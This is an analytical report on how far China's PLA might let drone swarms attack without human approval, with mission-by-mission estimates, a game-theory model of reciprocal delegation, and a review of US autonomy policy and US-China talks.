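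The best public evidence on whether a human or a machine gives the order to fire comes from a Norinco strike system that the PLA used in an exercise. Defense One reports that, according to the company's video, the system did almost everything autonomously except give the commands to fire. Norinco was promoting the system's automation and had good reason to advertise automatic firing too, so the exception is fairly credible. It is unclear from the video whether one command covered a single target or a whole list.

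At headquarters, the PLA is bringing AI closer to ordinary units in an advisory role. On 12 March 2026, an NUDT team led by Bo Huang published a paper in the journal *Command Control and Simulation* about a tool that combines language models with live battlefield data. According to CW Pakistan, the tool picks out key information, identifies tactical gaps and is already part of a command platform that can support battalion-level operations. This does not show that battalions routinely use it. The team suggests that it may be the world's first autonomous command tool integrated into front-line operations, but the tasks described are advisory, and the commander still has to act on its advice.

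None of this rules out secret units with more capable swarms. Nouwens considers it impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, because outsiders lack reliable information. Ditter found that Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024 showed an intent to accelerate work on drones after years of lagging, and ISW reports that in 2021 the PLA identified swarms as an area where it could aim to surpass the United States. The PLA's visible use of swarms may quickly catch up with these ambitions, but the public record does not yet show any ordinary PLA unit letting a swarm choose and attack targets on its own.

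### Estimates by mission

The estimates below are judgements, and the percentages only make the wording more precise. Each is the chance that the PLA, if it had a drone swarm it considered reliable, would authorize the swarm to complete its mission after launch without a person's approval. "Peacetime" includes patrols and standoffs with foreign forces, but not flights on a test range. "War with links cut" means a major war, for example over Taiwan, in which jamming has cut the drones off from their operators.

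| Mission | Peacetime | War with links cut | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting a set area | Likely (80%) | Almost certain (95%) | High |
| Decoys and jamming | Unlikely (15%) | Very likely (85%) | Moderate |
| Strikes on set targets | Very unlikely (under 3%) | Likely (75%) | Moderate |
| Strikes on targets found in flight | Very unlikely (under 1%) | Less likely than not (35%) | Low in war, high in peacetime |

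**Scouting** is the easiest mission to delegate because a mistake usually loses only time or a few drones. NUDT has publicly described drones searching an area together under interference, and PLA writers who insist on human control are mostly concerned with strikes. The peacetime figure is lower because a scout that strays into foreign airspace can cause a diplomatic incident. Commanders would probably keep a person watching and program the drones to turn back at a boundary.

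**Decoy and jamming drones** would get much more freedom to act on their own in war than in a standoff. In a standoff, a destroyer's captain might mistake approaching decoys for an attack and fire, so the PLA would want a senior officer to decide when to take that risk. In war, the two sides are already fighting, and the drones have to react to enemy radars within seconds. The main remaining worry is that they would also jam PLA units. Commanders can limit this by restricting the frequencies and area, but they can't correct a bad choice once they lose contact with the drones.

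For **strikes on set targets**, people choose the targets before launch, and the software decides which drone attacks which target and how to respond to losses. PLA commanders could view this like a cruise missile, which also needs no further approval after launch. It suits centralized planning, and an officer can truthfully claim to have made the final decision. The wartime estimate would be higher if the situation could not change during a long flight. The PLA might capture a targeted airfield, or leaders might agree to a ceasefire that could not be relayed to the drones. A short time limit on the order would reduce both dangers. While the links worked, commanders would most likely approve a whole group of targets at once, with someone able to call off the attack.

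The hardest case is strikes on targets that the drones find in flight. Jamming and speed give the PLA its best reasons to delegate here, but the Party's wish for control, the fear of blame and the poor training data also weigh most heavily against it. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, a notice of an article in The Diplomat, describes PLA-linked research on lethal swarms for urban warfare that could strike with minimal human oversight, so at least some researchers are preparing for it. But research costs little, and leaders can fund an option without deciding to use it.

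The 35 percent figure covers very different situations. An order to attack any working air-defence radar inside a marked zone for the next 30 minutes might have a 60 percent chance of approval, because few civilian objects emit similar signals and the PLA could lose aircraft if it delayed. An order to find and attack command vehicles in a city full of refugees and PLA troops might have a 15 percent chance. The figure for the city would rise if a landing were failing and the leaders thought they had little left to lose. It would also rise if exercises showed ordinary units practising such attacks with the link deliberately cut, and fall if they showed the drones breaking off the attack.

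## How each side's swarms push the other to delegate more

Rival militaries have to plan without knowing how much authority the PLA would give its software. If American commanders expect PLA swarms to attack without human approval, they may want to let their own drones do the same, and the PLA may then respond by delegating more itself. This process is called reciprocal pressure, and either real or expected delegation can drive it.

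### When a display changes a decision

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. A military has to choose whether its swarms may attack without human approval. If it allows this, it loses 3 from its own machines' errors, whatever the rival does. If it keeps the approval step, it loses 10 from being slower if the rival delegates, and nothing otherwise.

| Losses to the military that is choosing | Rival keeps approval | Rival delegates |
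|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | 0 | 10 |
| Delegate | 3 | 3 |

Let p be the chance that the rival will delegate. The expected loss from keeping approval is 10p, and the loss from delegating is 3. Delegating is therefore the better choice when p is above 0.3.

Suppose the military's analysts put p at 0.2. Keeping approval has an expected loss of 2, so the military keeps it. Then the rival broadcasts an impressive swarm demonstration, and the analysts raise p to 0.4. Keeping approval now has an expected loss of 4, so the military delegates, although the rival has fielded nothing and may still intend to keep approval. If the rival's analysts then make the same calculation about an opponent that has delegated, the rival delegates too, and each side loses 3 when both could have lost nothing.

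Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to do the same, so reassurance can work. But if delegating alone also gave a military an advantage worth 5, that would outweigh the harm from errors, and the military would delegate whatever it expected its rival to do. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which promises achieve little unless someone can enforce them.

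The rival will delegate only if its swarm works and its commanders are willing to release it. A film of drones hitting a target is evidence that the swarm works but very little evidence of willingness, so analysts who treat it as evidence of both will raise p too far. If the film leads analysts to raise the chance that the swarm works from 0.4 to 0.8, and they put willingness at 0.5, p rises from 0.2 to 0.4, as in the example. If they put willingness at 0.35, the previous section's wartime estimate for strikes on targets found in flight, p rises only from 0.14 to 0.28, and the military would keep human approval.

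### What the model leaves out

A rival that delegates may fight worse, because its swarm might waste half its drones on decoys or attack its own troops. If the rival's speed has only an even chance of helping it, the expected loss from keeping human approval falls to 5p and the threshold rises to 0.6. The demonstration in the example would then not change the decision.

Good defences also reduce the need to match the rival. If jammers, guns and microwave weapons cut the loss from 10 to 4, the threshold rises to 0.75. If they cut the loss below 3, the military should keep human approval even if the rival is certain to delegate.

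Defending against swarms also creates pressure to automate. Morris and colleagues report that the Hurricane 3000, a truck-mounted microwave weapon from the state arms company Norinco, has a claimed range of 3 kilometres against small drones. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in 72 seconds. A crew could approve a few shots in that time, but not dozens, so it would probably want an automatic mode. This may be one of the safer tasks to delegate because the targets have nobody aboard, but the crew still has to keep friendly drones and crewed helicopters out of the way.

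### Chinese reactions to American swarms

The clearest Chinese example of reciprocal pressure is a 2021 article in *National Defense Technology*, NUDT's journal. Ditter reports that it called for faster research on military swarms because American advances posed a "realistic threat". The article is good evidence that American work helped Chinese researchers argue for more of their own. But it did not call for letting swarms attack without approval, and NUDT was likely to benefit from any extra funding.

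Chinese authors have drawn encouragement from American failures too. In 2023, writers in *Weapon*, a magazine that Norinco sponsors, described a US Navy plan for a ship of 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes that would launch drones with an electromagnetic catapult. They blamed its failure on bureaucracy and the difficulty of controlling drones from a ship, and called China's progress "quite encouraging" by comparison. China has since built the Sichuan, a larger assault ship with such a catapult.

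One group of authors saw an American lead as a reason for China to speed up, while another saw an American setback as a sign that China was on the right path. Neither concluded that China could slow down. If Chinese planners want swarms anyway, mainly for a landing on Taiwan, American restraint would reduce their efforts less than the model suggests.

PLA writers also plan defences against foreign swarms. Ditter found that they worry about swarm attacks on PLA ships, especially during an invasion of Taiwan. They divide the defence into detection, "soft kill" (such as jamming), physical destruction and camouflage.

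On 4 January 2026, state broadcaster CCTV showed a PLA Navy unit starting its annual training with a drill against several waves of attack drones. A "blue force", which plays the enemy in PLA exercises, flew the drones very low towards maritime targets. The defending "red force" used missiles and other interceptors aboard ships. Morris and colleagues conclude that drone warfare is now part of the PLA's annual training requirements and no longer limited to one-off exercises.

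The account of the drill does not specify which country's drones the blue force was imitating or whether the ships' crews approved each interception. The drill is good evidence that the PLA takes enemy drone attacks seriously, but it shows a navy improving its defences, which doesn't require giving Chinese attack swarms more authority.

### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Hicks presented it as an answer to China's advantage in mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. Her argument was about the overall size of China's forces, and Chinese swarms were at most a small part of that argument. A speaker at a Brookings event (2025) recalled that the drones were supposed to be autonomous and cheap enough to lose. They could operate in swarms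 or individually.

Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes Replicator's struggles to stalled progress, inconsistent funding and the lack of a permanent home. In late 2025 the Pentagon folded the programme into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). According to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025), the new group was running wargames and working on larger, longer-range attack drones.

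The Pentagon then requested $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal year 2027, around 240 times the roughly $226 million it had in 2026. Part of the increase is a change in accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines spending on all uncrewed systems, including training and maintenance.

DAWG may receive only a small part of the request. The administration sought $53.6 billion of it through reconciliation, a budget procedure outside the annual spending bills. In September, Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me'* (2026) reported that this route was increasingly likely to fail, which would leave $1 billion. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* also lists $1 billion for DAWG. This amount would be less than 2 percent of the request, but still more than four times the 2026 figure.

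The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China first among four adversaries and recommends almost $92 billion above the administration's regular request for priorities that include drones and defences against them. The committee also wants steadier funding, warning that one-time payments will not bring lasting progress.

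On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced a larger successor, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate military service. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that planners aim to have the command operating by 1 October 2027 and to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. Congress still has to authorize the command, but the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not. After the November elections, Myers (2026), in *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress*, listed the command among the projects that could fail without funding.

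China is less prominent in the public case for these successors than it was for Replicator. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth justified the command with the lessons of Ukraine, and its account of his speech does not mention China. DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, cited Ukraine and American operations in the Middle East. He complained that an adversary could attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone. That price gap is a strong reason to want cheap drones and cheap defences, whether a person or a program chooses the drones' targets.

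### An American display

Chinese analysts also have American demonstrations to interpret. In autumn 2025 the US Navy used drones launched from one ship, the Cooperstown, to sink the retired warship Simpson in the Atlantic. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) called the drones an "autonomous swarm", but also reported that operations centres on shore coordinated the attack and that the AI processed images covering more than twenty classes of ship.

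This leaves open the same questions as China's Atlas test. Software may have recognized the target while people ordered the strike. The target, a retired ship with nobody aboard, also could not shoot back or jam the drones. A Chinese officer who read only the phrase "autonomous swarm" might conclude that the US Navy already lets software run an attack.

### Taiwan and Japan

Taiwan would be the most likely target of a PLA swarm. Asia Times suggested that Chinese drone carriers could attack Taiwan's radars and missile batteries to open the way for bombing. In 2025 Taiwan's defence ministry announced plans to buy almost 50,000 drones by the end of 2027. Ukraine's use of cheap drones explains the plan at least as well as the Chinese threat does, and the size of the order does not show how much Taiwan would let the drones decide.

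In January 2026, a PLA reconnaissance drone briefly entered the airspace of Pratas, an island that Taiwan controls, according to Taiwan's defence ministry. Morris and colleagues report that Taiwan responded with warnings on international radio channels. An air-defence system allowed to fire automatically might have shot the drone down before an officer could decide whether the incident was worth risking a crisis.

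Japanese defence white papers have mentioned CETC's flight of 200 drones. Japan's 2026 budget included about 100 billion yen for SHIELD, a plan to defend its coasts with large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles. A shortage of recruits gives Japan another reason to want them. But in 2024 Japan told the United Nations that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its example suggests that a state can respond to Chinese forces with more drones and still keep people in charge of the drones' attacks.

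### More drones or less control

A bigger drone budget is poor evidence of looser human control. A military can buy 50,000 drones and give each one a pilot, or buy 500 and let software choose their targets. Larger numbers create some pressure to delegate, but a military can relieve it by approving targets in batches or adding pilots.

The most direct evidence of pressure to loosen control comes from the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress. It reports that some senior American defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This is almost the same as the model in which each side pushes the other to delegate more. The view is also conditional, and the leaders' estimate of what China will do matters as much as what China has built.

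American rules already leave commanders considerable freedom. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command or operate a weapon. It does not require a person to approve every strike. A commander might satisfy it by choosing, before launch, the area, the kind of target and the time limit, provided the weapon has performed reliably in realistic tests.

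On 5 June 2026, in a memorandum called NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the annual reviews as a way to keep up with rapid advances in AI. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, a former marine, quotes NSPM-11's aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) feared that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

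Some of the order's terms guard against a loss of control. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that autonomous weapons must respect the chain of command and that commanders remain personally accountable. Other terms restrict software suppliers, which may not withdraw a model from military use on their own authority, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The Pentagon had earlier blacklisted the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let it use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

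The 90 days ended on 3 September. Vincent's later reports on the Autonomous Warfare Command mention no new rule on human judgement, so the 2023 wording is still the clearest public standard. Some senators want to write it into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not specify what that judgement would look like. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, which might do more to restrain careless use than another broadly worded requirement.

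NSPM-11 is therefore evidence of pressure to field autonomous weapons faster, which may mean weaker checks, but it is weak evidence that Chinese swarms caused that pressure. Gallego and CSIS describe aims related to speed and the progress of AI in general, and neither connects the order to a particular Chinese system. The 2021 NUDT article and the January drill show the PLA and its researchers responding with research and defences. They do not show the PLA giving up human approval because it expects the United States to do so.

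Gallego also identifies a risk that the model's fixed error cost of 3 leaves out. An enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops, hoping that an American ally would then close its bases to US forces. If this risk raised the error cost from 3 to 5, the threshold would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, so the more a military fears such tricks, the more certain it should be about its rival before it delegates.

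### Mirror-imaging and budgets

Analysts can misjudge a rival by assuming it would act as their own side would, which is called mirror-imaging. An American officer who expects junior leaders to use their initiative might assume that a PLA captain could release a swarm without asking permission. In the model, an analyst who estimates p at 0.35 when the true figure is 0.15 crosses the threshold by mistake.

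PLA writers use "on the loop" for some arrangements that Americans would call "in the loop", so an American who reads a PLA proposal literally may conclude that it removes an approval step that it actually keeps. Chinese readers could similarly misread NSPM-11's promise to remove "barriers" as a decision to remove people.

Budget interests can also lead people to exaggerate the pressure. Marks warned of lost "momentum" at a defence industry conference while DAWG was waiting for Congress to decide on almost $54 billion. Chinese companies have similar incentives. Ditter cites a financial report on Aerospace Rainbow, a Chinese drone maker, that estimated the PLA's demand by assuming that China would spend about the same share of its defence budget on drones as the United States. On that assumption, the market would grow from 6 billion yuan in 2023 to more than 10 billion by the end of 2025.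 This method can forecast higher sales when the American share rises, whether or not China needs the same drones.

The threat may still be real. Marks may be right about the cost of defending ships and still have a reason to describe it in the most alarming terms. But sales forecasts and statements in budget hearings should count for less as evidence than changes in the rules for using force.

### Whether it is an arms race

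In an arms race, rivals build up their weapons unusually quickly in response to each other. The NUDT article and Hicks's case for Replicator both fit that description. Much of the rest can be explained by both militaries studying the same wars. Hegseth and Marks cite Ukraine, and PLA writers cite Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh. Two armies that draw the same lesson from Ukraine will buy similar drones at about the same time, even if neither is reacting to the other.

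The timing of the American money supports this explanation. CETC had flown 200 drones together by May 2018 and showed its launch truck in 2020, yet DAWG received only $226 million for 2026. The much larger request followed years of drone warfare in Ukraine and the start of American operations against Iran. Chinese displays may have helped make the case, but they were not enough on their own to persuade Congress to spend such sums.

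In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the American analyst Paul Scharre rejected the label "arms race" for military AI as a whole. He argued that competition was still dangerous because militaries that believed they were in a race might test too little and field unsafe systems. Gallego's objections to the 90-day deadline concern much the same danger. In the model, too, a military can delegate because its analysts wrongly believe it is in a race.

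### First strikes and likelier war

The *PLA Daily* author who imagined a fully automated battlefield in May 2020 expected both sides to be more tempted to strike first. Suppose each side has ten launch trucks carrying 48 drones each, for a total of 480. If one side destroys six enemy trucks before they launch, the enemy has 192 drones left. Each side therefore has a reason to launch as soon as it detects an attack, and perhaps before.

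Human approval is both riskiest and most valuable in that situation. A delay of a few minutes could mean losing 288 drones, but an officer might use those minutes to discover that the "attack" was an exercise or a flock of birds. If both sides let software launch on warning, one false alarm could start a battle that neither government chose.

Drones may also make leaders more willing to fight. Chinese writers see lower casualties as one of the main advantages of uncrewed weapons, and some, writing in *Tank and Armored Vehicles*, another Norinco-sponsored journal, praised Azerbaijan for hitting Armenian targets with "zero casualties". The same advantage makes an attack politically easier. According to Asia Times, the Congressional Research Service has similarly warned that commanders might use uncrewed vessels aggressively because doing so puts no friendly lives at risk. That would make miscalculation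 at sea more likely.

Leaders can also find it easier not to retaliate for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Drones may therefore make small clashes more common without making every clash more likely to escalate. Swarms that can attack on their own are more dangerous, because a clash could escalate before a leader could stop it.

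### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have discussed military AI, but they have no public agreement on how much drone swarms may decide. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI in general. That November, in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement does not cover swarms with conventional explosives. After Xi and Trump met in November 2026, Scott Bessent said that humans should stay involved in military decisions, which is broader than the Lima statement but much vaguer. The ban China has proposed at the United Nations would not cover most swarms either.

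A stricter agreement would be hard to verify. Satellites can count launch trucks, but they cannot show whether the software inside requires human approval, and a technician could change that setting in minutes. In the model, a promise helps only if it lowers the other side's estimate of p, and neither military has much reason to believe a promise about software it cannot check.

The two sides could more easily agree on behaviour that both can see. They could announce large swarm exercises in advance, so that nobody mistakes a mass launch for an attack, and keep armed swarms a set distance from each other's ships in peacetime. Their existing rules from 2014 and 2015 for encounters between warships and military aircraft rely heavily on crews talking by radio, so negotiators would have to decide who answers the radio for a group of drones, and how quickly.
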